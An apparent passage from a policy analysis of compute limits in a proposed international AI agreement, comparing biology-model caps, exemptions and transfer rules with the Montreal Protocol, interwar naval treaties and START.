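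Under this draft, nobody could train another Evo 2 without an exemption, because the original used more than twice the limit. There would be a good medical case for one. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to build a classifier for mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It separated harmful mutations from others with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome 2, which predicts how changes in DNA affect particular types of human cell, might qualify too. The company opened it to non-commercial researchers in November 2026, according to *谷歌DeepMind发布新一代基因组AI模型* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 财经网.

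The 2023 order singled out biology models for scrutiny. Officials could reasonably classify a DNA model as medical technology, which would get it more compute, or as a biological risk, which would get it less.

An exemption also sets no limit on the total compute that exempt models can use. Under an annual budget, drafters could instead reserve a fixed amount for these models, as the US does with some HFC allowances for particular applications. One per cent of a 10^27 FLOP budget is 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the five models used together, and reserving it would leave 99 per cent of the budget for everyone else.

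Universities would probably benefit most from a reserve. They produce the great majority of publicly documented biology models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. The same analysis puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run in the high millions of dollars. If AI companies bid up permit prices until permits cost as much as the computing, that run would cost twice as much.

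A reserve for self-driving vehicles would raise fewer safety concerns, because a model that steers a car is of little use to someone who wants to make a weapon. Inspectors would still have to check that the model only drives. Otherwise a developer could add driving video to a general model's training data and count the whole run against the vehicle reserve.

### Where does biology end?

The 2023 order's lower threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model on a mixture of text and DNA. If DNA accounts for 60 per cent of the training, the developer must report the model. If it accounts for 40 per cent, the model is below the general threshold and needs no report, although the DNA training alone took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than all of Evo 2's training.

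Drafters could avoid this by counting only the compute spent on biological sequences, whatever their share of the training. A general model trained with 10^26 FLOP, 1 per cent of it on sequences, would then use 10^24 FLOP of the biology budget. But this rule would not cover a model that learned biology from textbooks and research papers.

General models can use that knowledge to plan experiments and explain why one failed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent that July. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model gave this much help.

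Developers of leading general models now routinely test them for dangerous biological capabilities. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro all had such tests and risk assessments before release. It found documented safeguards for 95 per cent of frontier language models, but for only 1.4 per cent of the other models in its database. These figures cover only documented safeguards and don't measure how well they work, and many of the smaller models may pose little danger. But the figures suggest that the companies with the most compute see a biological risk in general models, which a biology cap would not cover.

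A general model can also operate a specialised one. Anthropic's *EDEN by Basecamp Research* describes a connector that lets Claude use EDEN to design antimicrobial peptides, short proteins that kill bacteria, and to rank possible vaccine targets. When Basecamp Research announced the connection in June 2026, it reported that 97 per cent of the peptides EDEN designed were active against priority pathogens in the laboratory. One worked about as well as a last-line antibiotic in infected mice.

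The results for EDEN are impressive, though they come from its developer and university partners. They don't show how much Claude adds, because the laboratory tests measured EDEN's designs. If Claude does add something, a biology cap would restrict only part of the combination. EDEN's training would count toward the cap, but Claude's training and its reasoning while using EDEN would count as general compute.

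### How much of the risk would a biology cap cover?

Epoch AI doesn't consider compute the main constraint on biological AI, and thinks compute may matter even less for misuse. Data availability and quality seem to matter more. Phil Lorenz, Basecamp's chief technology officer, similarly says in R&D World's *Basecamp partners with Anthropic, NVIDIA for genomic database* that "bigger models alone aren't enough". His company has an interest in this view, since its main asset is a private collection of genetic data.

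Evo 2 provides better evidence. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants, out of its training data. When they tested the model on human viruses, its predictions had no correlation with how well viral proteins worked, and its output was essentially random when they tried to make it produce such proteins. Training on those viruses in place of some of the other DNA would have taken the same number of FLOP, but would probably have made the model more dangerous.

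FLOP are therefore a poor weight even inside a biology basket. They also vary with the type of model. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialised protein models such as AlphaFold, which predicts proteins' shapes. A biology cap weighted by FLOP would count the typical AlphaFold-style model as about a tenth of a protein language model, regardless of how much harm either could do if misused.

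Brixi and colleagues warn that further training could undo their precaution. Training the largest Evo 2 on another billion letters of DNA would take about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/400 of the old reporting threshold. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's database are already fine-tuned versions of others, and 58 of them build on ESM-2.

A cap on new training also doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded. *A world model of protein biology* reports that the research organisation Biohub assessed the risks of its 2026 protein models before releasing them for anyone to run. Biohub's website restricts requests involving controlled pathogens and toxins, but that filter doesn't apply to a copy on someone else's computer.

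Extra inference can improve biological designs too. Brixi and colleagues had Evo 2 propose DNA in stretches of 128 letters, used other models to predict how closely each candidate matched a target pattern, and continued from the best two. With 30 or more candidates at each step, the designs scored about 0.9 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. The score came from the same models that guided the search, so it doesn't show that the designs would work in cells. But the result suggests that a developer short of training compute could partly compensate by generating more candidates.

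A cap on large biology runs would probably cover only a small share of the biological risk from AI, though none of this evidence gives a percentage. The cap would apply mainly to large research models such as Evo 2, and would miss general models, small specialised models and adapted copies of published models.

The best argument for some separate rule is that scale may matter more in future. Larger versions of Evo 2 were better at completing genes, and Biohub reports that larger ESMC models also capture protein structure better. A reporting threshold like the one in the 2023 order would let governments track this trend without prohibiting the research. Rules on who may train on dangerous sequences would address the risk more directly than a FLOP limit.

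### Exempting uses instead of substances

The Montreal Protocol also had to deal with uses that governments wanted to protect. Its exemptions for methyl bromide, a fumigant that has its own group, show how much the design of an exemption can matter.

Countries fumigate some traded goods, such as timber and fruit, to kill pests before shipment or on arrival. Article 2H excludes the methyl bromide used for this from a Party's calculated level, so no limit applies to it. The treaty's technical advisers estimate this use at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year since about 2000, with no lasting decline.

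For other uses, such as treating soil before planting strawberries, developed countries had to stop by 2005 unless the Parties approved a "critical use". A government had to apply for a stated tonnage, show that growers had no feasible alternative and justify the request again for later years. The Parties approved about 9,550 tonnes for the United States for 2005, or 37 per cent of what it had used in 1991. By 2016 the approved amount had fallen to about 235 tonnes, and the United States then stopped applying.

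Essential-use exemptions for CFCs followed the same pattern. The largest were for asthma inhalers. Developed countries received exemptions for thousands of tonnes a year in the late 1990s, and the inhaler exemptions ended in the mid-2010s, after manufacturers had switched to other propellants.

The rules may not fully explain the contrast. Inhaler makers and strawberry growers found substitutes, while exporters often use methyl bromide because the importing country's plant-health rules require it. Still, governments had to justify the amount they requested each time they applied for an exemption for strawberry growers, which they never had to do for exporters.

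MIRI's exemption for medical technology could be open-ended or limited in practice, because Article IV(4) sets neither a total nor an expiry date. An open-ended exemption would give developers a lasting reason to describe their work as medical. If officials instead approved a stated number of FLOP for each project and required a new application every year, developers would have to show that they still needed the compute and that a smaller model wouldn't be enough.

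## How much transfer between baskets should be allowed?

A treaty with separate caps can let its members move part of one cap to another. It might limit transfers to a fixed share, allow them in one direction only, or require a member to give up two units for each one it gains. Or it can set an overall cap, with lower limits within it on whatever worries governments most. Naval and nuclear arms negotiators used versions of all these designs.

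### France's single total and Britain's categories

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but not of cruisers or submarines. Pen and Sword's *Warships After London* describes how navies then competed in submarines and in cruisers of the largest size allowed, 10,000 tons. France and Japan in particular used these ships to make up for having fewer battleships.

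When the League of Nations began work on a wider agreement, France wanted a single total for each navy. The French delegate, Joseph Paul-Boncour, said his country wanted to decide for itself how many smaller ships to build, according to the Manawatu Times' *Britain Proposes Numerical Limit* (1927). Britain wanted a limit for each category of ship. Its delegate, Lord Cecil, thought the French plan would leave navies free to compete in the size and gun power of their ships. Sweden suggested a total for every navy, category limits for the great powers only, and advance publication of everyone's building plans.

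A single tonnage total would have counted a ton of submarine the same as a ton of battleship. President Hoover devised a formula for comparing the fighting strength of different ships, which might have provided weights. In 1929 the American delegate offered to explain it in confidence, but TIME reported that neither Britain nor Japan had asked to see it by the time the talks adjourned.

In 1928 Britain and France tried to settle the dispute by limiting fewer types of ship. Their draft, sent to Washington in *The French Chargé (Sartiges) to the Secretary of State*, capped four classes and left out destroyers, cruisers with guns of 6 inches or less, and submarines of up to 600 tons. This would have repeated the weakness of the 1922 treaty, because a navy could have built more of the ships the draft left out.

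The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930) combined the two positions. Each country would have a total tonnage and declare how it planned to divide that total among categories. It could change the division later if it gave notice before starting to build the extra ships and kept each category below a second, higher limit. Navies of up to 100,000 tons, an illustrative figure, could move tonnage freely among surface ships. For larger navies, the permitted transfer would shrink as the total grew. The disarmament conference that received the draft never adopted it, but the sliding scale would suit AI quite well. A country with a few thousand chips can do little harm by moving compute between uses, while the same percentage transfer in the United States or China could free enough compute for a very large training run.

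### What navies did with the London treaty

Britain, the United States and Japan had already agreed on category limits in London in April 1930. The tonnages below come from NavWeaps' copy of the treaty, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Heavy cruisers were cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches.

| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
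|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Article 17 let a country transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the limit for the category receiving it. The United States could therefore move 15,000 tons into destroyers or 14,350 into light cruisers. Article 17 didn't apply to heavy cruisers or submarines.

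Article 18 added a one-way exchange for the United States. In place of each of its last three heavy cruisers, of 10,000 tons each, it could choose 15,166 tons of light cruisers. The negotiators probably chose that number to bring the American cruiser total level with Britain's, rather than to reflect how much a heavy cruiser was worth in battle. If the United States made all three swaps, its cruisers would total 338,998 tons, two tons less than Britain's 339,000.

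There were also limits inside the categories. For example, ships over 1,500 tons could make up no more than 16 per cent of a country's destroyer tonnage.

The category limits applied on 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired, so the disputes came in its final year. Britain wanted to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit and hoped to negotiate this amicably. Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, replied that the United States would prefer Britain to invoke Article 21. This "escalator clause" let a country exceed its limits if it believed shipbuilding by countries outside the agreement threatened its security. The others could then make proportionate increases in the same category.

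Britain invoked the clause, and the United States kept 40,000 extra tons of destroyers too. It also planned to transfer another 19,000 tons from cruisers to destroyers under Article 17, according to a New York report in the Evening Star's *British Naval Strength* (1936). That is 10 per cent of the 190,000-ton limit after the escalator increase, not of the original 150,000 tons. If the report is right, invoking the escalator also increased the permitted transfer.

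Japan didn't have enough old destroyers to use its full increase, so it proposed to keep 15,598 tons of old submarines as well. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* reported that the British weren't very alarmed, but the United States objected to moving destroyer tonnage into submarines. In December the United States told Japan that it could keep the submarines by invoking Article 21 for them directly. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that Washington accepted Japan as the sole judge of its own security needs. Japan invoked the clause, which put it about 30 per cent over its submarine limit.

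Britain could also move ships between categories by changing their guns. *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* (1936) reported a plan to fit smaller guns to three heavy cruisers, which would then count as light ones. Britain at first meant to give up an equal tonnage of other light cruisers, but by December it had invoked Article 21 and decided to keep five light cruisers above its limit. Japan responded by keeping one, of 3,120 tons (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*).

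These were mostly old ships under a treaty about to expire, so they are weak evidence of how transfers would work in a lasting agreement. But the escalator clause clearly loosened the limits more than the transfer rule did. A transfer into destroyers used up cruiser tonnage, while the escalator raised one limit without lowering another. An AI agreement with strict transfer rules and a broad exception for national security would have the same weakness.

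### Limits within limits on nuclear warheads

The 1991 START treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads and set lower limits within that total. Under Article II, no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. Of those, no more than 1,540 could be on heavy land-based missiles and no more than 1,100 on mobile land-based missiles.

A side with 4,900 warheads on missiles and 1,100 on bombers could move 500 from missiles to bombers but not the other way. The inner limit therefore allowed shifts toward bombers, which take hours to reach their targets, but not toward missiles, which take minutes. The counting rules also favoured bombers, because a bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

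Within these limits, the two sides kept quite different forces. The United States put the largest share of its warheads on submarines, while Russia put most of its warheads on land-based missiles. France had wanted this kind of freedom for its navy, and START allowed it without letting either side put all its warheads on the weapons the other feared most.

### An illustration with ten units of compute

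The numbers in this example are invented to show how the rules differ. Suppose a developer's capability depends equally on its training compute $T$ and its inference compute $I$:

$$K=\sqrt{T \times I}$$

With separate caps of 8 units for training and 2 for inference, it can reach at most √16 = 4. If it can divide the 10 units freely, it does best with 5 of each and reaches 5.

A transfer rule like the London treaty's lets the developer move 10 per cent of the receiving cap. It can then move 0.2 units from training to inference, which gives √(7.8 × 2.2), or about 4.1. If the rule allowed 10 per cent of the cap it was taking from, the developer could move 0.8 units and reach about 4.5. Which cap the percentage is based on matters a great deal when one cap is much larger than the other.

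Even a large discount on transfers may not stop trade. Suppose the developer gets only half a unit for each unit it gives up. It would still trade 2 units of training for 1 of inference, raising its capability to √(6 × 3), or about 4.2. At the starting split, an extra unit of inference adds as much capability as four units of training, so the discount would have to take at least three-quarters of each transfer to stop all trade. The 1 per cent offset that the EPA required on CFC conversions would leave the developer's capability just below 5.

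The table compares these rules under three assumptions about what matters. Each number is the highest score the developer can reach.

| Rule | Both, equally | Training only | Inference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caps of 8 and 2 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Transfers up to 10% of the receiving cap | 4.1 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| Transfers either way at half value | 4.2 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Total of 10, with at most 8 for training and 4 for inference | 4.9 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
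| Free transfers from training to inference only | 5.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Pool of 10 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Pool of 8 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

When training and the performance of existing models matter equally, the one-way rule allows as much capability as a full pool. When only training matters, it allows no more than separate caps would, so a government worried about training alone could safely allow it. A government worried about how well existing models perform could not.

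With the same total, a pool never restricts capability more than separate caps do, but it sometimes restricts it just as much. If training counted four times as heavily as inference, so that $K=T^{0.8}I^{0.2}$, a developer free to choose would pick 8 and 2 anyway. If the two were perfect substitutes, every split would give the same result. For most language tasks, the measured exchange rates fall between the case where training and inference count equally and the case where training counts twice as heavily. Pooling raises the score by 25 per cent in the first case and by 5 per cent, from 5.04 to 5.29, in the second.

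Shrinking the pool can change whether it or the separate caps allow more capability. A pool of 8 units allows no more capability than the separate caps whenever training matters at least as much as inference. The developer gives up 2 units of compute in exchange for the freedom to divide the rest between training and inference.

The example can't show which rule is best, because the capability governments want to limit is partly what customers pay for. It also treats capability as one number, although governments may want to slow new models, limit how many copies are running or prevent misuse in one field.

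### Slowing the most capable new models

Separate caps make the most sense for this aim. Take the annual budgets from the inspection example, 10^26 FLOP for training and 9 × 10^26 for inference. The threefold yearly fall in training needs that MIRI cites gives a rough way to convert extra compute into time:

| Transfers into training | Largest training total | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | – |
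| 10% of the training budget | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1 month |
| 10% of the inference budget | 1.9 × 10^26 | 7 months |
| Unlimited | 10^27 | 25 months |

A transfer of 10 per cent of the training budget would bring new models about a month sooner, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for letting companies correct a poor forecast. Unlimited transfers would bring them about two years sooner.

Even a sealed training budget would need a limit on each run, because a developer could otherwise put the whole budget into one. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP per run and a pool of 10^27, developers could train a hundred models at the limit but none above it. Many would probably train right up to the limit, as navies built cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons. The limit would make pooling the rest much less risky, although inspectors would have to check that a hundred declared runs weren't really parts of a single run.

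### Limiting how much AI is at work

A pool works much better if governments care more about the number of AI systems replacing workers or doing research. In the same example, pooling could raise inference by at most 11 per cent, from 9 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, but it could raise training tenfold, because pooling loosens a small cap much more than a large one. A government that wanted to limit inference could accept the 11 per cent increase or make the pool a tenth smaller, and inspectors would not have to separate training from inference.

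Research by AI systems uses both kinds of compute, and a pool covers both. A separate limit on AI research inside the pool would address the concern more directly, but inspectors would have to know what each agent was working on. From outside, an agent fixing a bug in a company's training software may look much like one fixing a bug in its payroll system.

Under a pool, a company that expects a large profit from its next model may move compute from customers to training, and customers would then face higher prices or slower answers. Separate caps prevent the company from using the customers' share for training, but it could still use that share for its own research agents. Governments could instead require companies to reserve part of the pool, say 8 × 10^26 of the 10^27 FLOP, for public services and outside customers, leaving at most 2 × 10^26 FLOP for everything else.

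### Preventing misuse in one field

A limit inside the total works best for a dangerous field, because it can stop compute from moving into the field without stopping it from moving out. Suppose biology models may use at most 10^25 FLOP of an annual total of 10^27. Compute that biologists don't use can go to chatbots or weather forecasts without making biology any riskier.

Here too, the effect of a 10 per cent rule depends on which cap the percentage is taken from. Ten per cent of the biology limit is 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what was used to train Evo 2, while 10 per cent of the limit for everything else is nearly 10^26 FLOP, about ten times the whole biology limit.

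If governments set the compute aside to protect research, they need the opposite rule, which lets universities receive more from the general pool but stops them from selling their share to AI companies. A basket meant both to restrict biology and to protect it would need to block transfers in both directions.

The argument for leaving biology in the general pool is that rules on dangerous data and access to models would apply under any cap. If governments adopt those rules, a separate limit on biology may add paperwork but little else.

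### Bargaining, cheating and notice

A pool requires only one number for each country, which should make it easier to negotiate. But when France proposed a pool in the 1920s, its rivals refused because they wanted to know which ships it would build. Separate caps give them that assurance, but each cap must be negotiated. The London treaty needed a special article to let named British cruisers retire early and Japan replace one of its own. A transfer percentage is useful in such talks because countries that want a pool and countries that want separate caps can bargain over how high to set it, with a higher percentage being closer to a pool.

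Transfers can also reduce cheating. Under sealed caps, a company that needs more training compute can get it only by passing training off as inference. If it can transfer some openly, it has less reason to lie, and inspectors get a record of what it moved. A steep discount weakens this effect. If a company has to give up two FLOP of inference for each extra FLOP of training, it can keep one of those two by mislabelling the training as inference.

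The transfer limit also has to be large enough for inspectors to enforce. In the inspection example, a 5 per cent sorting error hid 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training. A limit of 10 per cent of the training budget is 10^25 FLOP, less than a quarter of that amount. A company could exceed the limit several times over without inspectors noticing, so a sealed cap or a 10 per cent rule would do little to restrain training until inspection methods improved. In the meantime, a smaller pool may protect better, even for governments that would prefer separate caps.

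Whatever share governments allow companies to transfer, they should require notice before a company uses the transferred compute, much as the League's draft did for warships. Late notice would matter more for training than it did for Greece's CFCs, because the company would already have the model by the time an authority rejected the transfer, even though the authority could deduct compute from next year's budget.
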